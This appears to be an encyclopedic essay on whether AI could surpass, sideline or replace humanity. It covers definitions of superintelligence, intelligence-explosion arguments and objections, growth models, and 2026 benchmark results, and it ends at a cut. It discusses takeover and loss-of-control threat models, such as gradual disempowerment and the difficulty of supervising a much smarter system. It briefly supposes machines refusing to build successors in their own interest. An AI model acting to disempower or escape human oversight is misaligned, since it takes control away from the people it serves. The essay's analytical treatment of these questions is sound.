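# Could AI surpass and sideline humanity, and would that be wrong?

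## What it would mean for AI to surpass, sideline or replace humans

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers both to computer systems that do what would otherwise take human thought and to the attempt to build them. Writers have wondered since at least 1863 whether machines might outdo the people who make them, and what would then become of those people. Such a machine is now usually called a *superintelligence*, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Nobody has built one, though some researchers expect one within a few years and others think it is decades away. They also disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe, a triumph or something people could live alongside.

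The question is partly factual (will AI overtake humans, and will people still matter if it does?) and partly moral (would it be wrong to let that happen?). Both parts are harder to answer when a single word such as "surpass" covers everything from AI beating people at chess to human extinction.

### A short history

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English author Samuel Butler. It treated the lever, the screw and the pulley as primitive forms of mechanical life and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" (quoted on the website History of Information). The mathematician Alan Turing similarly expected machines to take control at some stage, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio (Turing, 1951). *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of such ideas (Muehlhauser,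 2012), dates the next step to 1959, when the statistician Irving John Good described a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines. In 1965 he called this an *intelligence explosion*. The roboticist Hans Moravec forecast human-level machines by 2010 in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In 1993 *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Moravec's date has passed, and about four years remain in Vinge's range. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned of the danger in 2000 in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the source of much of the vocabulary in use now.

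In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as CBS News reported in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%. Max Tegmark of MIT put the chance of losing control of AI in the next few decades "way above 50%" if companies keep racing without restraint. By contrast, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that current systems come nowhere near the general capabilities of humans, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected AI to take years, if not decades, to match the full range of human skills.

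These statements conflict less than they seem to, and a reader could consistently accept all three. Hubinger was talking about extinction, Tegmark about humans losing control, and West about AI matching humans in every area.

### From surpassed to replaced

The mildest claim is that AI exceeds humans at some tasks. This has long been true, since calculators beat people at arithmetic and chess programs beat every living player. It implies very little about the stronger claims, because a program that can defeat the world chess champion may be unable to plan a weekend trip.

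A much stronger claim is that AI exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, which is called superintelligence. AI could reach this level without sidelining people. If the first superintelligence ran on one very expensive computer, and its owners only let it answer written questions, people would still build the houses, try the criminals and vote in the elections. The definition covers only cognitive ability, so a superintelligence might be unable to do physical work.

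*Sidelining* means that humans continue to exist, but their work and decisions no longer shape what happens. This can happen without a coup, through *gradual disempowerment*, in which humans lose influence in small steps as AI takes over the work that made institutions depend on people. For example, a government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them content, but that reason is weaker if its taxes come from machines instead. Sidelined humans could still be numerous and comfortable. The standard comparison is with gorillas, which still exist but whose future now depends more on human choices than on anything they do.

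*Replacement* means that humans cease to exist, or dwindle away, and artificial beings take their place. If an AI system killed everyone and then broke down for lack of maintenance, humans would be extinct but not replaced, and hardly anyone defends that outcome. People who defend replacement have in mind successors who go on to do something worthwhile.

The remaining claim is that humans survive only in altered form, each person either linked permanently to an AI system or turned into software. This is a separate possibility rather than the last rung of the ladder, because humans could disappear without anyone surviving in this way, if the last generation had no children and the machines kept running. If instead the last biological human died while ten billion software copies of people lived on, it would be hard to say whether humanity had ended. The answer would depend on whether a copy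 of a person is still that person, which counting the copies could not settle.

These stages also need not happen in order. Software that does a job slightly worse than a person, at a hundredth of the wage, could push people out of work without surpassing them in anything but price. Similarly, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. Its evidence is that groups of humans have repeatedly exploited fairly small leads in science, technology and planning. This is suggestive, but those groups all had the same kind of brain, so it is unclear how far the pattern applies to AI.

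### What counts as superintelligence

Good (1966) gave the first careful definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (later writers usually date it to 1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought that human survival depended on building one early, and that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Retellings often drop this condition, which makes Good sound much more confident than he was. For example, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the sentence just before it.

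*Superintelligence Reading Group* quotes Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The definition includes "virtually" because humans can't be beaten in some domains. At noughts and crosses, for example, a perfect player can only draw against a competent child. In *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, Yudkowsky graded machine performance within a single domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman or strongly superhuman, with "optimal" at the top for cases where improvement is impossible. On his account, a superintelligence is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. The grades are also useful for describing present AI systems, which can be superhuman in one domain and subhuman in another.

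*Narrow AI* handles particular tasks, such as chess or reading X-rays, while *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) could do any cognitive task that a human can. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) complain, with some justification, that writers use AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably. They propose reserving "ultraintelligence" for an AI that can also improve its own architecture. This is tidier than Good's definition but departs from it, because he thought the ability to design better machines followed from surpassing people at everything, machine design included. They also class today's chatbots as narrow AI, which is odd because they say narrow systems lack versatility, and a chatbot that translates, writes programs and explains tax law does not obviously lack it.

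A less noticed ambiguity is who the machine has to beat. Good compared it with any one person. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote of systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole", and Tegmark similarly described to CBS News an AI, or a mass of AIs, smarter than all eight billion people together. The gap between these standards is large. A machine somewhat better than the best physicist, the best lawyer and the best general would roughly meet Good's definition but might still lose to a well-organised country.

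Bostrom also distinguished three forms that superintelligence could take, which *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter guide for an online reading group on his book, summarises. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. His illustration is a simulated human brain on fast hardware. At ten thousand times normal speed it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it would get through a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. (The sum is right: a thousand years is about 8.8 million hours.)

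A *collective superintelligence* is a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing cognitive system, including companies and states, across many general domains. Bostrom imagined a planet with a million times the Earth's population and ordinary telephones. If one Newton or Einstein is born for every ten billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive there at the same time. A reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* objected that Europe produced Newton with fewer than 200 million people in 1700, and that, by the reader's own count, the number of significant advances per scientist fell a thousandfold or more between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. The reader gave no published data for the count, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Either way, adding minds does not clearly increase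 intelligence in proportion.

A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom held that such a mind would be at least as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's or an elephant's. This form is the hardest to picture because nobody has met a mind beyond the human range. Bostrom also held that each form could in time invent the other two, so which comes first may matter little in the long run. It could matter a great deal early on, because people with enough patience could check the work of a mind that was only faster than ours, or of a large group of minds no smarter than ours. If they could not follow the reasoning at all, it is not obvious how they would supervise it.

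A superintelligence need not be wise or good. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) counted wisdom as part of intelligence. His 2014 book of the same title used the term more narrowly, and warned that a society could be collectively superintelligent and still get the most important things wrong. The later usage is safer in a moral argument because it doesn't make a superintelligence good by definition.

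### Minds, links and moral standing

A *brain–computer interface* is a device that connects a computer to the nervous system and reads signals from it or sends signals to it. Patients with locked-in syndrome, who are awake but almost completely paralysed, have used such devices to move a cursor by thought. *Merging* goes much further, joining human minds to AI so closely that the two act as one system, whether through an implant or by copying the mind into software. To make such a copy, which Bostrom calls whole brain emulation or uploading, researchers would scan slices of an actual brain, build a detailed three-dimensional map from the scans, and simulate the mapped parts on a computer. Nobody has done this to a human being. Someone who had merged with AI might count as a *posthuman*, a being descended from humans or made by them whose capacities lie far outside the human range. This definition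 also includes an AI successor with no human memories.

*Consciousness* means having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red, which a thermostat presumably does not. Good's and Bostrom's definitions concern only performance, so a machine could in principle meet either without being conscious. A being has *moral status* if its interests count for their own sake. A dog has moral status, so kicking it wrongs the dog itself and not just its owner. Many philosophers think that only conscious beings have this status. If they are right, nothing would go well or badly for anyone in a world handed over to unconscious machines, however much the machines did.

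*Speciesism* is giving a being's interests more or less weight only because of its species. Critics compare it with racism, and in this debate they accuse people of it who would favour humans over AI systems no matter what those systems were like. Someone who favours humans because they believe humans can suffer and machines cannot is not a speciesist, even if they are wrong about machines, because the ability to suffer would matter morally in any species.

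### Four attitudes and two kinds of evidence

Most people who have thought about these outcomes take one of four attitudes, and some combine them. *Successionism* is the view that AI taking humanity's place would be good, or that we should welcome it, usually because the successors would have more of whatever makes life valuable. Others want humans to stay in charge, if necessary by not building superintelligence at all. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September 2026 for a bill to ban superintelligence, CBS News reported. A third group hopes for coexistence, with humans and AI systems each having a secure place and neither owning the other. A fourth group wants humans to merge with AI, an idea that Sam Altman of OpenAI and the engineer Kevin Warwick have both defended.

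Choosing between these attitudes requires facts, but facts can settle only part of the question. Evidence on whether AI will surpass or sideline people comes from tests of AI systems against humans, employment figures and experiments with implants. One such measure is an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Because the events lie in the future, we also need theory and forecasting, which can fail, as Moravec's forecast for 2010 did.

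No measurement of that sort could show whether the outcome would be wrong. Nor could any measurement test the *further-loss view*, which holds that human extinction is bad for more than the harm done to those who die, because of what is lost afterwards. Philosophers can, however, apply a principle to other cases and see whether they still accept it. For instance, somebody who says that greater intelligence gives AI a right to our place has to explain why it would not give clever people a right to the homes of slower ones. Surveys are useful here, but they record what people want, and majorities have wanted indefensible things.

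The most common mistake is to confuse whether AI will replace humans with whether that would be wrong. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane list Gabor's law, the maxim that whatever is technologically possible ends up being realised, among the reasons why companies go on building AI. The maxim is doubtful as a generalisation about history, and they themselves point out that regulation shapes technical progress. Even if it were true, it would only predict that someone will build a superintelligence, which would not justify their doing so. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and believe that replacement will not happen because it would be monstrous. Bostrom kept the two questions apart in 2009. He argued that superintelligence was possible and would be of pivotal importance, but called it an open question whether the consequences would be for better or worse.

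A large part of the moral argument depends on whether an AI successor would be conscious, that is, whether it would have experiences. This is a question of fact, but scientists have no agreed test for it. Asking the machine is not much help, because a system trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

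## Theoretical arguments that machines will outthink humans

Good argued that if engineers built a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity, an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine would be a better designer than the people who built it. It could therefore design a better machine than they could, and since it was itself the best they could do, it could design a machine better than itself. The new machine would be a better designer still, and the process would repeat.

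The reasoning shows at most that each machine could build a better one, not how much better or how long that would take. If the first machine scored 1 on some scale of intelligence, its successor 1.5, the next 1.75 and the next 1.875, each machine would be more intelligent than its maker, but none would ever reach 2. A machine that met Good's definition could also outperform each engineer at a chip company and still design worse chips than the company does. Running many copies of the machine might make up that difference, but there would be no such simple fix for improvements that keep shrinking.

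### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument in premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

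1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the claim is much more cautious than Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban.

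Chalmers gave two reasons to expect human-level AI. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people should in time be able to simulate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. The argument from evolution is weaker than it looks, because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, and intelligent observers could only find themselves on a planet where it had succeeded. Like Good, Chalmers measured intelligence only by what a system does, so neither reason depends on whether the machine is conscious.

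He based the step from AI to AI+ on the idea of an *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into software is not extendible on its own either, since a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. But programmers can improve almost any program, and a learning algorithm that reached the human level would probably have room for improvement too.

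The step to AI++ depends on what Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*, the assumption that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises at least in proportion. If each machine builds a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after a hundred generations the last machine is nearly 14,000 times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers himself gave halving gains as an example of how the thesis might fail. The argument for AI++ depends on which of these cases is closer to the truth, yet the thesis drew little attention at first. In a reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on it.

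His evidence for it was thin. He pointed out that a fairly small difference in design ability separated Alan Turing, who could design a computer, from an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) replied that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Both criticisms seem right. A thesis about a long chain of machines needs evidence from more than one point in the chain, and the example concerns design skill more than intelligence.

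Another objection is that the argument treats intelligence as one quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked, even roughly, on one scale, and expects even the most capable AI to fail sometimes at seemingly obvious tasks. Chalmers had already pointed out that the argument still works if we replace intelligence with any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, provided that other abilities we care about rise with it. As he acknowledged, the argument then depends on whether they do, and skill at programming might bring skill at physics without any skill at making peace.

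Chalmers sorted the ways the intelligence explosion could fail to happen into three groups. *Structural obstacles* would prevent the feedback, because intelligence might have a ceiling near the human level, humans might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or each gain in intelligence might lead to a smaller one. *Correlation obstacles* would confine the explosion to abilities that matter little. *Manifestation obstacles*, which he called defeaters, would leave the ability to build better machines unused because of disasters, shortages of resources, or a human decision not to go ahead. The machines might also decline to build successors, perhaps because they saw that doing so was against their own interests. Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was a lack of motivation or active prevention, though he doubted that prevention could succeed forever. When he discussed the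 subject at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not block such research, because it would fear that a foreign power would finish first.

### Silicon against neurons

The argument that machines could surpass us also rests on physics, and Bostrom's 2014 book compares brains and computers at length. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at several billion clock cycles a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, while optical fibre carries them at about 200 million metres a second. A signal takes nearly a thousandth of a second to travel ten centimetres through a brain, and in that time light in a fibre could travel more than 150 kilometres. Engineers could therefore build a computer far larger than a head whose parts still communicate as quickly as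 those of a brain.

Memory and copying may matter more than speed. People forget most of what they read and can keep only a handful of items in mind, whereas a computer stores exact records and its owner can buy more storage. A medical school needs years to train each new doctor, but an AI system that had learned medicine could be used in ten thousand hospitals as soon as somebody copied it and found the computers to run it.

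These facts show that the human brain is not close to a physical limit, but they don't show that anybody knows how to build a more intelligent machine. The brain makes up for its slow parts by running tens of billions of them at once, on about 20 watts. Faster hardware also doesn't bring a proportional increase in intelligence. Thorstad points out that the number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Good himself, in a passage reproduced at organism.earth, wrote that machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation and people had the advantage in imagination. In 2010, Chalmers thought that AI lacked good algorithms rather than hardware.

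People also disagree about how much copying would help. *rebooting the singularity*, a forum post about a paper co-written with Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, led to an argument over an imaginary machine-learning researcher called Ava. The post's author thought that *n* copies of Ava would do about as much good research as *n* newly hired engineers, or more, since a company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker candidates. A commenter replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science advances through disagreement between different people. That objection is reasonable for large numbers of copies, but developers could train several different systems and copy each of them. Even with some waste, copying removes the need to raise and educate new researchers, the slowest step in expanding a research team.

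### A simple growth model

An equation makes it easier to see what people are disagreeing about. Let *I* stand for machine intelligence and *t* for time in years:

dI/dt = k·I^r

The left-hand side is the rate at which intelligence rises. The constant *k* scales this rate, and the exponent *r* determines how strongly it depends on the machine's current intelligence. If *r* is 0, a brilliant machine improves no faster than a dull one. If *r* is 1, a machine twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, so intelligence grows by a steady percentage, like compound interest. If *r* is above 1, the percentage itself keeps rising.

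If *I* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.5 a year, the equation gives *I* = (1 + *t*/4)² for *r* = 0.5, *I* = e^(*t*/2) for *r* = 1, and *I* = 1/(1 − *t*/4)² for *r* = 1.5.

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | grows without limit |

Nothing physical becomes infinite, so for r = 1.5 the equation must stop being true some time before the end of year four. More importantly, the curves diverge sharply after looking so alike. At the end of the first year the fastest is only 14% above the slowest. Real data are much noisier, so it would be hard to tell which curve one was on.

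Chalmers's proportionality thesis corresponds to r = 1 if each generation takes equally long to build. Most people who expect an explosion expect faster growth than this. In 1996 Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time. Because the researchers run on those computers, the second doubling takes one calendar year, the next six months, and the next three, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This corresponds to r = 2 in the equation. Yudkowsky later withdrew the estimate. Thorstad describes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months.

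So the dispute is largely about *r*. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called the key issue the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning roughly how much extra intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. We have no reason to expect *r* to stay the same as machines improve. World population, for example, grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth has slowed instead, and about eight billion people are alive in 2026. The value of *r* also depends on how we measure intelligence. If *I* grows by a steady percentage, its logarithm rises in a straight line. Both could be reasonable scales, so anyone who claims to know *r* should say what units they are using.

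### Do good ideas run out?

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he denies that AI will then improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than us. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and his main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation), and in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. From 1971 to 1991 rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two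 years, but between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of research on chips fell eighteen-fold, and the industry maintained the pace only by adding enormous amounts of labour and money.

The chip example can also support the opposite conclusion, because progress continued for four decades while ideas got harder to find, as the number of researchers grew. Human researchers are slow and expensive to train. The number of AI researchers would grow as fast as people could buy chips, and each advance would also make them better at research. If the research force grows faster than the difficulty, progress accelerates even though every improvement is harder than the last. Thorstad is right that harder problems lower *r* and that using machines does not make the problems easier. But AI labour raises *r*, so its size remains unknown. His objection works best against the most extreme claims, because they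 depend on many rounds of improvement, over which even a slight fall in productivity compounds into a large one.

He also argues that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. The project still takes ten days, so the gain is limited to tenfold unless the remaining work is also sped up. Building chip factories and power stations, for example, takes time however clever the designer is. Even so, a tenfold gain would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. *Rebooting the singularity* uses this point to separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which it considers nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that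 AI could quickly improve itself enough to matter for safety.

Thorstad's remaining evidence is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they seem, because strength in these games is measured in Elo points, and every extra 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten. A linear gain in Elo points is therefore exponential growth in the odds. This objection doesn't apply to weather forecasts, but their accuracy can't exceed 100%, so some slowing of gains was inevitable.

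### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, made a different objection in 2017, and Crivello quotes his summary of it in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He also argued that our environment, not our brain, currently limits our intelligence, and that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation. On this view, a better brain would gain little by itself. Someone born 20,000 years ago with Einstein's brain would not have discovered relativity, because there was no mathematics to learn.

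Yudkowsky replied to Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued, among other things, that AI had recently made very fast gains at Go without any self-improvement in Good's sense, so AI can progress rapidly without the rest of civilisation keeping pace. Go favours his argument, though, because its whole environment can be simulated on a computer. A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum discussion of Chollet's essay, compared his claim to saying that faster processors and disks are useless until you also upgrade the keyboard and mouse.

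The joke is unfair, because a real environment can slow research far more than a keyboard slows a computer. A drug trial, for example, may need to follow patients for five years. But Chollet's conclusion does not follow from the fact that surroundings matter. A chimpanzee raised in a human home, with books and a patient teacher, does not learn algebra, so brains matter a great deal even in the same surroundings. AI systems would also start with our civilisation's stored knowledge rather than having to rebuild it. The objection applies with more force to medicine and engineering than to AI research, where most experiments run on computers, although those computers are expensive.

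### Measuring the feedback

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how strong the feedback is now. The team, led by Tom Cunningham of METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked whether AI progress would now speed up by itself even if the number of researchers and computers stopped growing. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration* and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time.

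Their model centres on algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a system of a given ability. On one measure, better algorithms had cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about 700-fold by 2026. Efficiency feeds back on itself in two ways. Past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find better algorithms. Adding the two effects gives the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises when efficiency rises by 1%. This number is the *r* of the growth model, applied to efficiency instead of intelligence. If *r* is below 1, progress slows towards a stop unless people keep adding researchers or chips. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady percentage rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates.

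To compare this with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

- **The return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They took both to be tripling every year, so the return is about 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability** comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many tests. They estimated it at 6.5, which means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
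- **The effect of capability on research** is the extra research productivity that one more index point brings. They had almost no direct evidence for it, so they worked out how large it would have to be.

Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each additional point must make AI research at least 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 models.

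Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's own staff have since reported, in a survey, that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9% a point. The gain would have had to be about ninefold to meet the threshold throughout that period. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seems to be getting stronger, and they do not rule out that it will reach the threshold in the near future.

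This is probably the best estimate available, but it is fragile. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as they acknowledge, which would put the true value further below the threshold. However, an average over 16 points can hide a rise, and the latest points may be worth much more than the early ones. The return to research is just as uncertain. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If everything else is unchanged, that lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the present 9%. On the other hand, OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold in the first half of 2026. If total research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, the return is lower and the threshold higher. The data don't establish whether the present value is above or below the threshold,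 though they do make the most dramatic values of *r* look unlikely for now.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, that compares the strength of the feedback from self-improvement with the rate at which research gets harder. In its model, the pace of progress doesn't reveal whether AI development has passed the critical value, because development can pass it before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without ever passing it.

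Even if the line were crossed, the acceleration might not last. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones. Some improvements have a clear limit, since code that already runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency can only double. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect growth in spurts. They also think that AI could speed up at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, without speeding up elsewhere. Experiments are a further constraint. By one estimate they cite, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. If research needs ever more experiments, cleverer AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for computers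 to run them. This is a version of the bottleneck Chollet describes, although his objection otherwise looks weakest in AI research.

### Overtaking without an explosion

Almost none of these objections would keep machines below the human level. Thorstad's are about the rate of growth, and he allows that diminishing returns may not be a great threat to research that goes only slightly beyond what we know. In the growth model, r = 0.5 produces no explosion, but intelligence reaches a hundred times its starting value after 36 years. With r = 1, this takes a little over nine years. Someone can therefore reject the explosion completely and still expect AI to overtake us, although the arguments for an explosion and for superintelligence are often presented together.

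AI could overtake humans without improving itself, because human engineers can keep making better systems. They did so with chess programs, which became unbeatable without designing their own successors. Developers have increased the computing power they use for training four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This progress could stall, because it depends on money, electricity and permission to build. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But a stall would keep people ahead only if it began before AI passed the human level and lasted.

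The machines also would not have to be much cleverer than humans. In the pessimistic case, where the gains halve each time and the total levels off at 21%, a series that began at the level of the best human scientist would end with a system somewhat better than any scientist alive. Its owners could run it at many times human speed and in as many copies as they could afford. Chalmers likewise argued that a limited rise in intelligence, combined with a large rise in speed, would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

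Three things would keep humans ahead: a ceiling on intelligence at about our level, a permanent limit on our ability to build anything smarter, or a decision to stop trying. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. This seems right, since a brain has to fit in a skull and run on the energy from a few meals a day. A limit on what we can build is harder to rule out, because nobody has yet built a system that is better than people at everything.

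An explosion would mainly reduce the time people have to respond. Cunningham and colleagues expect a rapid acceleration to make it harder for workers to adjust, to outpace laws and regulators, and to turn a small technical lead into a large advantage for one company or country. It would also leave less time to find and correct faults in the systems. If growth were spread over thirty years, a government could pass a law, see that it did not work and pass a better one, but on Bostrom's eighteen-month curve, more than half of the doublings come in the final month.

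## What tests and achievements show about AI against human ability

By the end of 2026, the best AI systems had become too good for several of the tests that researchers use to compare them with people. One had also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. This is strong evidence that AI can beat people at some very hard tasks. It is weaker evidence about how AI compares with human ability as a whole, because nearly all of it comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check.

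### Tests that became too easy

METR measures an AI system's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and giving the system the same tasks. The horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the system succeeds half the time, estimated from a curve fitted to the results. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released by OpenAI in March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR also estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though later estimates by others are closer to four months.

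In May 2026 METR reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The horizon is the task length at which a system would fail half the time. METR can't estimate it precisely when a system completes nearly all the tasks, because the horizon is then longer than the longest task. METR therefore considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Longer tasks would help, but timing people on a month-long task would mean paying several skilled people for a month each.

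A system with a 16-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace an employee for two working days. If a job consists of ten tasks of that length in a row, and the system gets each one right half the time, it will finish the job about once in a thousand attempts unless somebody catches its mistakes. If it got each task right 80% of the time, it would still finish only about one job in nine.

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well an AI system handles unfamiliar tasks. It puts the system into small game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to find out by trial what its moves do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the environments. The best AI system scored 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

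The foundation also published a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same day, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves, rather than from any improvement in Astra. The foundation got 62.7% with a standard harness that favours no developer, and 99.9% with one that includes features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. Only the lower score allows a fair comparison between models, and it puts Astra well behind people. The higher score is more relevant to what people could do with Astra in practice, since they don't have to use the standard harness.

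FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the set and cut it to 43 problems in between. The corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so faulty questions may have caused some of the early failures, but they could not explain most of the rise.

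### The Riemann hypothesis

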